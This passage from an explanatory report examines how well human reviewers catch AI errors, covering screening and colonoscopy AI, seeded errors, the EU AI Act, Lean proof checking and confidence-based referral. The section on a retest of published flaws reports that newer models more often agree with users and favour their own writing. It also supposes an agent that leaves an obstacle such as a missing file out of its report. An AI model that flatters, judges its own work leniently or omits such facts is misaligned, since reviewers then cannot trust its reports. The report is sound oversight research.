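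The trial compared AI with no AI, so it didn't test what happens when the AI itself improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of the same software on mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The improvement was therefore limited to cancers that radiologists were already finding.

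We can see how this affects a catch rate by using the mix of cancers in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a separate study with 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. We count any cancer without the top score as missed by the software.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed | 290 | 231 |
| Of these, found by radiologists | 122 | 62 |
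| Of these, missed by radiologists too | 168 | 169 |
| Radiologists' catch rate for the software's misses | 42% | 27% |

The researchers applied the software to old mammograms, so the radiologists did nothing differently, but their catch rate still falls by 15 percentage points. The number of cancers missed by both the radiologists and the software hardly changes. A hospital that bought the newer version would get a more accurate product but little additional protection, at least against cancers that its radiologists miss.

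*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests why combining people and software can still help. The software gave its top score to 40% of the interval cancers and to only about 9% of mammograms from women without cancer. It could have drawn attention to many cancers in mammograms that two radiologists had cleared, although a top score is not a diagnosis and radiologists in practice also see the lower scores.

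### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to test AI advice on a broader range of questions than mammogram reading. Their 2025 study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a program that used a language model to review their notes during the visit and interrupted them only when it found a potentially serious problem. Independent doctors later reviewed records from a sample of visits.

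The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. These figures include all errors that remained at the end of the visit, whether the clinician made them alone, the program missed them or its advice introduced them, so they measure total error more fairly than a catch rate would. Over time, clinicians with the program also made fewer mistakes before it intervened, which suggests that they learned from it.

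The reviewers saw only the written records, and clinicians may write fuller notes when a program is reading them. The difference was smaller on a more direct measure of harm. When clinicians had the program, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, and that difference could be due to chance. The clinician also wrote the first version before the program checked it, which preserves the clinician's own practice and first judgement. The result may therefore not carry over to an adviser that writes the diagnosis for a clinician to approve.

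### What doctors find when the AI is off

In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the evidence that such assistance helps is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to doctors' unassisted work once AI is routine. It compared 795 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards.

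Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the rate fell within months. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about 6 of every 100 patients the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one. The skill-maintenance model predicts this kind of loss of skill, but not that it would happen so quickly.

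Something besides lost skill probably changed too. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the earlier rate without AI. Either lost skill outweighed the usual benefit of AI assistance, or the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, so each may have been more hurried.

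Even if AI caused the whole fall, the fall was in examinations done without AI. It matters when the equipment fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that has none. It would also matter for catching what the AI misses, but only if doctors search as badly with the AI on as with it off, which the study could not establish.

### Published flaws that newer models have lost

Language models change much faster than medical software. In November 2026, Stanford researchers reported on whether the models' known faults had persisted. They took 50 widely cited behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared from the newer models, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which draws on *Nature*'s report.

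Behaviours lasted about 16 months on average after someone described them. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic within about six weeks, but they continued to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years. Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026, in Russian) reports that about 60% of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication.

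Three behaviours had become stronger. Newer models more often approved of what the user preferred, more strongly favoured their own writing over that of people or other models, and were worse at producing random numbers. The first two make checking harder. A reviewer who asks "This looks right to me, do you agree?" gets less help from a model that tends to agree. A model that favours its own writing is a poor judge of it, which adds to the problem that Goel and colleagues found when judges assess models similar to themselves.

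The retest is good evidence that developers remove flaws once people have described them, but weaker evidence about flaws in general. Developers are most likely to have read about widely cited behaviours, and a new model's training data may include the exact prompts. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may still miscount those in a rarer word. The list also had to come from flaws already described, which excluded any new kind of error that nobody had noticed, so the total number of flaws could rise even if all 50 behaviours disappeared.

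The flaws that replace the old ones may also be harder to catch. For example, a new model might take fewer improper actions than its predecessor but more often fail to mention an obstacle that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file. A user can discover an improper action by looking at what the model did. Failing to mention the missing file is an omission, which was the hardest kind of error to catch in written reasoning and research papers.

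### Invented references

According to UA.News, the newest models in the retest seldom or never invented academic references. In published papers, however, invented references are becoming more common.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. The number of references to non-existent works rose sharply once language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. That averages more than one for every 17 papers from 2025, since the 2.5 million also include papers from earlier years. The invented references were spread across many papers, with few in each. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers.

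The two trends are compatible. The papers from 2025 could not have used models released in late 2026, and many people do not use the newest model, according to Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University cited by UA.News. More people also use models now, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. More recent papers will show whether better models have since brought the count down.

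The rise is surprising because these errors are easy to catch. Anyone can search for a title online and find that the paper does not exist. Yet authors left them in, and Yin concludes that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction. People can therefore let through large numbers of detectable errors because they do not look for them. The references do seem somewhat plausible, since they disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent, and a familiar name may discourage a search.

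Some editors do check references. El Comercio's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían contener citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial*, an account of an analysis by *Nature* and the company Grounded AI, quotes an editor of a political economy journal who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of false references. Such checks can be automated, but if they eliminated invented references, the absence of those references would be a poor guide to the errors that remain. A reference to a real paper that does not support the claim would pass Yin's audit and most automatic checks, and detecting the error requires reading the paper.

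### Errors that never enter the record

Every record of errors leaves out those that nobody noticed. If *N* is the number of answers and *s* the chance that an escaped error later comes to light, the number of escaped errors on record is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *s*.

A fall in recorded errors can mean a lower error rate, better checking or a lower *s*, the share of errors that surface. Suppose an older adviser lets through 20 errors per 1,000 answers and half of them surface, so the record shows 10. A newer adviser lets through 24 per 1,000, but only a quarter surface because they are subtler, so the record shows 6. A manager relying on the record would see a 40% improvement, although the number of errors let through has risen by 20%.

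Errors also take time to surface, which adds to the distortion. If half of the escaped errors still hidden surface each year, only about 16% will have surfaced three months after release. A version that has been out for three months will then appear to have made less than a third as many errors as an equally good version from the same supplier that has been out for a year. Since suppliers replace language models every few months, the current version nearly always has this advantage.

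The analysis that El Comercio describes shows how much an error estimate can depend on which publications people check. Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and reviewers examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that the suspect references in 22 were real, and could not decide on 13. Scaling up from the 65 to about 7 million publications gives the estimate of more than 110,000 with invalid references. This assumes that no publication outside the top 100 has an invalid reference. If 1% of the other 3,900 or so also had one, the count would rise from 65 to 104 and the estimate to nearly 180,000.

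Recorded errors can also rise because people look for them more closely. Editors who have read about invented references will find more of them, even if authors submit no more than before. An audit such as Yin's avoids this problem by applying the same check to papers from every year.

The screening trial avoided most of the problem too, because it followed both groups of women for the same time and the missed cancers were found when they caused symptoms. In the Polish colonoscopy study, however, an adenoma that a doctor overlooked does not appear in the data, so the detection rate cannot distinguish patients whose adenomas were missed from patients who had none. Having a second doctor repeat some of the examinations would have helped tell them apart.

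A subtler weakness of expert review is that the expert may miss the same errors as everyone else. Yamada could count only the errors that an annotator recognised. If the neural translation contained two more major errors that neither the annotator nor any student noticed, the students' true correction rate would be 57% instead of 68%, and they would have left an average of 5.2 major errors each instead of 3.2. Assuming the statistical translation contained no unnoticed errors, nearly four in the neural translation, on top of the ten that the annotator found, would cancel the improvement over 2014.

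## Keeping human checks effective when errors are rare

Planted errors can measure how much reviewers miss and also give reviewers a reason to keep looking as the adviser improves.

### Paying for seeded errors

The impossibility theorems show that a bonus for accurate output becomes weak or very expensive as errors become rare. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to correct seeded errors instead. Each time the adviser gives an answer, the employer replaces it with a wrong one with probability *ρ*. The employer already knows the right answer in these cases and pays a bonus *b* if the reviewer supplies it. Reviewers decide how carefully to read before they know which answers contain a seeded error.

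As before, let *q*(*e*) be the catch rate at effort *e* and *c*(*e*) the cost of that effort. If *μ*(*b*) is the satisfaction that the bonus brings, a reviewer can expect to gain

*ρμ*(*b*)*q*(*e*) − *c*(*e*)

from each answer. The reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The adviser's error rate does not appear in this condition because the reviewer's earnings depend on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the adviser makes.

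If the reviewer from the earlier bonus example has *q*(*e*) = *e*, an effort cost of *e*²/2 and no aversion to risk, effort equals *ρb*. An employer who plants errors in 5% of answers must then offer a bonus of 16 to get an effort of 0.8. The reviewer earns it on 4% of answers, so the employer pays an average of 64 per 100 answers, whether the adviser is wrong 1% of the time or 0.1%. Getting the same effort with a bonus for every correct answer would cost almost 8,000 per 100 answers at the 1% error rate.

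This employer could plant half as many errors, double the bonus and pay the same on average. But reviewers who dislike risk would want the bonus to more than double. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the bonus, for example, an employer who plants half as many errors has to quadruple the bonus, which doubles the average cost.

The scheme also requires the employer to keep track of the seeded errors. In 1,000 answers from an adviser with a 1% error rate, this reviewer would miss ten of the 50 seeded errors and about two of the real ones. Unless the employer removes the missed seeded errors before anyone acts on them, the scheme will add more errors than it prevents.

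Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers never change a correct answer. Without that assumption, a reviewer could collect every bonus on yes-or-no questions by reversing every answer without reading it. To prevent this, an employer would need to include some answers it knows to be correct and deduct money when a reviewer changes them.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers, using survey data from after the 2020 US election and data on proteins. They combined it with a method for choosing which cases to send for review. The combination cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data, and 70% less on the protein data, to estimate a quantity with the same precision. It still did better when the simulated reviewers responded to the bonus only 25–75% as strongly as planned. But the researchers programmed the simulated reviewers to respond to bonuses, so these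 experiments can't show that a bonus would make people read more carefully.

The field experiment by Epping and colleagues comes closer because it tested real people. More frequent targets in the feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms, which suggests that seeding may work partly by making people more willing to flag.

### Seeds that reviewers recognise

A reviewer who can tell seeded errors from ordinary answers has no reason to read the ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer who can only partly tell them apart still has some incentive to read ordinary answers, though a weaker one. How much effort the reviewer puts into an ordinary answer then depends on how likely they think it is to contain a seeded error.

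Seeded errors that are easy to recognise reduce checking and make it look more effective than it is. Suppose the reviewer in the example recognises half of the seeded errors at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the other answers contain an error, so the reviewer's effort on those answers falls from 0.8 to 0.41. The reviewer catches all of the obvious seeded errors and 41% of the other seeded errors, so the employer records a catch rate of about 71%, while the catch rate for real errors is 41%.

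One remedy is to reuse the adviser's own past mistakes, which look like ordinary output because the adviser produced them in normal use. However, an employer can reuse only the mistakes that somebody caught, so the collection leaves out the kinds that everyone misses. It also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model, and it grows slowly when the adviser is accurate. If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 answers and reviewers catch half of its errors, collecting 50 past mistakes takes 100,000 answers.

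Altering correct output is a quicker way to create planted errors, but they may be too easy, as they were in the database system described earlier. Yin and colleagues argue that easy planted errors can still be effective in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much more effort than fixing it. A planted error that is easy to fix will keep people reading as long as they have to read closely to find it, but the employer can't use it to measure what share of the real errors they catch.

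### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already use seeded errors on a large scale. Software inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' luggage, a practice known as threat image projection. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules also attach consequences to the results. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the inserted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

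Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the item was oddly placed or because no attacker would have left it there (for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse). The problem was more common when the software added the item to loose belongings in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of inserted items on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The unrealistic images can explain only part of any gap, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must also have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Real threats could still be harder to catch, since an attacker might hide a weapon better than the software does.

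The results are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more inserted items also do better on a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend inserting more items into bags while keeping some in trays, so that screeners keep checking both. Similarly, if an employer plants errors only in the figures in an AI's advice, reviewers will learn to check figures and skim the text.

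The study did not test whether threat image projection helps screeners find real weapons. The technique's wide use shows that organisations can run a seeding scheme for years, but is not in itself evidence that the scheme works.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but each may also make less effort because the other is there. In the earlier bonus example, a reviewer who earns 5 for each correct output catches half of the errors when the adviser is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose two people check each answer independently and both earn the bonus if the final output is correct. Catching an error makes no difference if the other person would have caught it anyway, so each chooses

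*e* = *pR*(1 − *e*),

where *p* is the adviser's error rate and *R* the bonus. With *pR* = 0.5, effort falls from a half to a third. Together they catch 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of errors, compared with 75% if neither had slackened. Paying each of them for the seeded errors they personally catch would avoid this, because neither could rely on the other to earn the bonus.

Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for it in two experiments with about 60 people each. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. They had to move the mouse over each blurred image to sharpen it, so Cymek could measure how much of it they inspected and for how long. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair.

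In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had found. Neither inspector made less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals, but also raised more false alarms.

In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter, which contained nine targets.

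| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, shown the marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

When first inspectors knew that someone would see their work, they searched for longer than people working alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Each group had only about 20 people, so Cymek could have missed a modest drop in effort.

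Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found more loafing. Second inspectors who had other tasks to do at the same time checked much less when they saw a reliable partner's results. In one study of a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring automation side by side together checked no more of its decisions than a single person did. In a proofreading study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

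The proofreading result matters most here because anyone who reviews AI output is in effect a second inspector who can see a reliable first inspector's work. Adding another person who sees both the AI's answer and a colleague's approval may achieve little. Hiding the colleague's verdict adds no cost beyond paying for the second reviewer's time, but it doesn't help with errors that both people would misjudge, such as the English phrases that Yamada's students misunderstood.

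### Deciding before seeing the advice

An employer can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given one. The trivia teams studied by Gor and colleagues worked this way and rarely abandoned a correct answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that force people to reflect. One design made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

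The main drawback is that people do all the work themselves, which removes much of the reason for having an adviser. Another arises when the adviser is much more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time and a reviewer 80%, on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 206 of every 1,000 questions, and the adviser will be right on 198 of those. A reviewer who keeps their original answer in a random tenth of these disagreements will reject about 20 correct answers and fix about one error.

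Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice is therefore more useful for flagging possible errors than for deciding the case. An organisation could send disagreements between the reviewer and the AI to someone who has time to investigate them, or use the method only on a sample of cases. A sample would also give reviewers the unaided practice that maintains their skills.

### Making the advice easier to check

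People check more when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where they made the AI's answer much easier to verify, but not on easy mazes, which people could check without help. This may explain why other explanations help less than hoped, since an argument for an answer doesn't make the answer easier to verify. Some of the displays that Shi and colleagues tested lowered the share of errors people caught.

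In the bonus example, if checking costs *ke*²/2, the reviewer chooses effort *e* = *pR*/*k*. Halving the cost parameter *k* doubles effort. But if the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 1%, *k* has to fall to a tenth of its original value to keep effort the same.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from a program that was correct on either 65% or 90% of them. Everyone saw the program's scores for each vehicle. Some also saw how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as thunderstorms, so they could look for a factor it had left out or miscalculated.

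The extra detail made people faster and better at using correct advice, and eliminated their tendency to reject good advice from the less reliable program. It did not help them catch bad advice from the more reliable program. People using that program rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the extra detail and 67% without it. People using the less reliable program rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations when they had the extra detail.

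Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked at the detail less closely when the program was usually right, but they did not track where people looked. The evidence that rejections of wrong recommendations fell from 76% to 65% is also fairly weak, since reliability had no significant effect on rejections when they analysed all four groups together. Even if the drop is real, it does not mean that more errors went uncaught. The share of wrong recommendations that people followed rose from 24% to 35%, but cutting the number of wrong recommendations by about a third would offset that rise. The share of missions on which the program was unreliable fell by much more, from 35% to 10%.

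### Setting a target for unaided checking

Reviewers may also work with an automated checker, such as a program that scans code for faults. A high catch rate for the two together is weak evidence of how much the reviewers would catch if the checker broke down or was given work it could not handle. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a way to set and test a target for how much reviewers should catch in those cases.

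Their method uses *d′*, the measure of how well a checker can tell wrong work from correct work. If people and the automated checker contribute independent evidence, the squares add up:

*d′*² = baseline + expertise + automated checker.

The baseline is what people without special training achieve. An organisation chooses the catch rate it wants without the automated checker and the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. These two rates determine the *d′* it needs, and subtracting the baseline from the square of that *d′* gives the required expertise.

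In Gan and Gan's illustration, which comes from a model rather than a real organisation, reviewers with a 5% false-alarm rate catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it. These rates correspond to a *d′*² of 8.96 with the checker and 2.71 without it. Of the 8.96, the checker contributes 6.25, expertise 2.46 and the baseline 0.25.

To catch 90% of errors without the checker, these reviewers would need a *d′* of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93, or 8.56 when squared. That requires 8.31 units of expertise, 3.4 times what they have. If the organisation could accept false alarms on 20% of correct work while the checker is down, 4.26 units would be enough.

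Skill also fades while people wait for training to take effect. If an organisation loses 10% of its expertise each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, it needs to start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the expertise it requires. Training that begins after the checker fails won't help during the first few months.

In the model, a better checker can also leave people less prepared. When the checker works well, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so an organisation that weighs costs against harm pays for less practice.

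| Automated checker | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, including breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the one with the worst (15.0%). Requiring the organisation with the best checker to catch at least half of errors during any breakdown would raise its costs by about 15%. This requirement makes most sense where a burst of missed errors would be worse than the same number spread over several years.

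Testing reviewers against the target is feasible but imprecise. With 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25, which is small enough to show that the reviewers in the illustration fall far short of a 90% target, but too large to detect one period's loss of skill. The test also removes the effect of rarity, because half of its cases are wrong. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers under such conditions than in the clinic. The test therefore measures what people are able to catch, which may be well above what they catch on an ordinary day.

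Some industries already require workers to practise, though they don't set a minimum share of errors that workers must catch. Gan and Gan report that a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after other safeguards are applied, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

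According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this article unchanged but weakened a separate duty to train staff, who no longer have to reach any specific level of AI literacy.

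The obligation does not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now take effect on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law take effect on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Reviewers at the organisation in Gan and Gan's illustration could receive clear information and a warning about overreliance and still be able to catch only half of the errors unaided. Gan and Gan note that another article requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training but does not specify how they should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

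Making people aware of overreliance is also a weak remedy. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that training and instructions had not prevented overreliance on automation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that supply AI, when overreliance also depends on design and on the setting where people work. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case may know about overreliance but not have time to check the AI's advice.

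The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Cymek's review suggests this will work better if neither sees the other's verdict first, which the article does not explicitly require.

### When to drop routine review

If reviewers catch few errors and sometimes change correct answers, an organisation may do better without them. Suppose an adviser is wrong on a share *p* of answers, and reviewers fix a share *h* of its errors but spoil a share *f* of its correct answers. Review then adds more errors than it removes whenever

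*p* < *f*/(*h* + *f*).

Reviewers who fix half of an AI adviser's errors but introduce errors into 1% of its correct answers add more errors than they remove once the adviser's error rate falls below about 2%. If each of the adviser's errors does 20 times as much damage as one the reviewers introduce, review still reduces the total damage until the error rate falls to about 0.1%, not counting the time it takes.

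Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. Poorly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. Gan and Gan's model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work. They say an organisation may need few or no human reviewers in reserve if it has another reliable check, can safely delay the decision, or can bring in independent experts in time.

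In the Swedish breast-screening trial, removing the second reader from most mammograms seemed safe. But at least one person still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that removing the only human check would be safe.

An organisation that wants to drop review should first measure how many errors its reviewers fix and how many they introduce. Independent experts could do this by auditing the original and reviewed versions of a sample of the adviser's answers. If the reviewers fixed few errors because they missed most of them, better review might still be worth paying for.

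## Safeguards that do not depend on a reviewer's attention

Some safeguards work just as well when errors are rare, because they don't require anyone to stay alert. They still miss some kinds of errors, and these matter more as an adviser improves, since they may come to make up most of the errors that remain.

### Checking a proof by machine

A proof checker is a program that rejects a mathematical argument if any step doesn't follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. A day after the release, the Lean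 and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, applies the same logical rules to every step. A mistake is no more likely to pass if it looks plausible or if it is the only one in 17 million lines.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already done this, because the statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to the proof. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

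The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 a verification expert, Ramana Kumar, announced that he had used AI to refute the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* that he then found his method could make Lean accept a false statement. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the bug report.

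To guard against such bugs, volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also have a mathematical proof, based on set theory, that they accept no invalid argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

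Other statements are much harder to check. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version could pass the kernel. A misstatement that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because it could have a valid proof. The statement of one recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

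Readers may also overestimate how much a machine has checked. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) write that an AI can change an argument while translating it into Lean, so a valid formal proof does not show that the written one is correct. Their examples include OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that this proof is logically flawless, but that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question.

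### Wrong models with right answers

Most advice has no formal statement to prove, but a program can still test parts of it. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) studied tests for a common business task in which an AI turns a written problem into equations and a program called a solver finds the best plan. For example, the problem might be to deliver goods as cheaply as possible with at most 200 van trips.

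Li and Hai planted single faults in correct models. In one set of 5,545 faulty models, 23.8% still gave the right optimum for the numbers in the problem, so comparing their answers with known correct ones would not reveal the faults. If the AI leaves out the limit of 200 trips, for example, the answer is still right as long as the best plan needs only 150. The fault shows up once demand grows and the best plan needs more than 200, and by then the company may have used the model for months.

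The tests change the numbers in a model and check how the answer changes. Raising a budget should never make the best plan worse, and with no demand to meet, the cost should be zero. The tests caught 40.4% of the faulty models that gave the right optimum, so about 14% of all the faulty models in the set would pass both these tests and a comparison with the correct answer. The tests flagged none of 326 correct models, while an earlier method that relied on a tuned threshold flagged 54.9% of them.

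These results depend on a correct list of what each number in the problem means. When the only list came from the AI-written model itself, the share caught in a wider set of faults fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. For omitted limits, it fell from 42.9% to zero, because a limit missing from the model is also missing from its list. When an AI extracted the list from the text, the tests also flagged 155 of 562 models that gave the right answer, and about three-quarters of these false alarms came from mistakes in the list.

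### Referring uncertain answers

An adviser can also decline to answer, or refer the case to a person, when its confidence is low. Suppose reviewing a case costs *k*, an escaped error costs *D*, and the adviser's confidence *s* is its estimated probability of being right. If the reviewer would fix any error, referral is worth the cost when

(1 − *s*) × *D* > *k*,

or when *s* is below 1 − *k*/*D*. If a review takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 200, the adviser should refer every answer with a confidence below 95%.

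The figures below are invented, but both advisers in the table are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

| Confidence | Older adviser: answers | Older adviser: errors | Newer adviser: answers | Newer adviser: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 200 | 70 | 40 | 14 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Above 95% | 500 | 10 | 900 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 30 |

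With the older adviser, reviewers receive 500 cases and fix 90 of the 100 errors. With the newer one, they receive 100 cases and fix 18 of the 30. The newer adviser makes fewer errors, but 12 escape instead of 10 because it is confident about many more of its answers. It is still the better choice, since reviews and escaped errors together account for 3,400 minutes instead of 7,000. Catching more of the escaped errors would take much more review time, because reviewers would have to read 75 of the newer adviser's confident answers to find one error, compared with about six of its referred cases.

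Referral has an advantage over asking people to review everything. Errors make up 18% of the cases the newer adviser refers, compared with 3% of all its answers, and the search experiments suggest that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

Real AI models are often less well calibrated. Li and Hai asked AI judges whether optimisation models were correct and found that the judges rejected correct ones as confidently as faulty ones. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, wrongly rejected 12 of 60 correct models, and taking a majority vote among five of its verdicts reduced this only to seven. Repeated sampling also failed to expose some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers in the household-robot test.

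Abstaining more often does not guarantee that a model's remaining answers are reliable. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half of OpenAI's factual questions and was still wrong on more than half of the rest.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

Confident errors are in the cases that nobody reviews, so an organisation has to sample those cases to estimate how many errors they contain. It should choose the sample at random, because auditors who pick cases that look suspicious will tend to miss the same errors that the adviser's confidence score did not flag.

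The sample size depends on how many errors the organisation can tolerate. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that *V* unflagged answers contain fewer than *A* errors takes about 3*V*/*A* audits that find no errors. If a hospital has 10,000 unflagged answers a month and can tolerate 100 minor errors, it needs 300 audits. If it can tolerate only five serious errors, the rule gives 6,000, which is too high because the rule doesn't account for the share of answers already audited. The exact figure is about 4,500, nearly half of all the answers.

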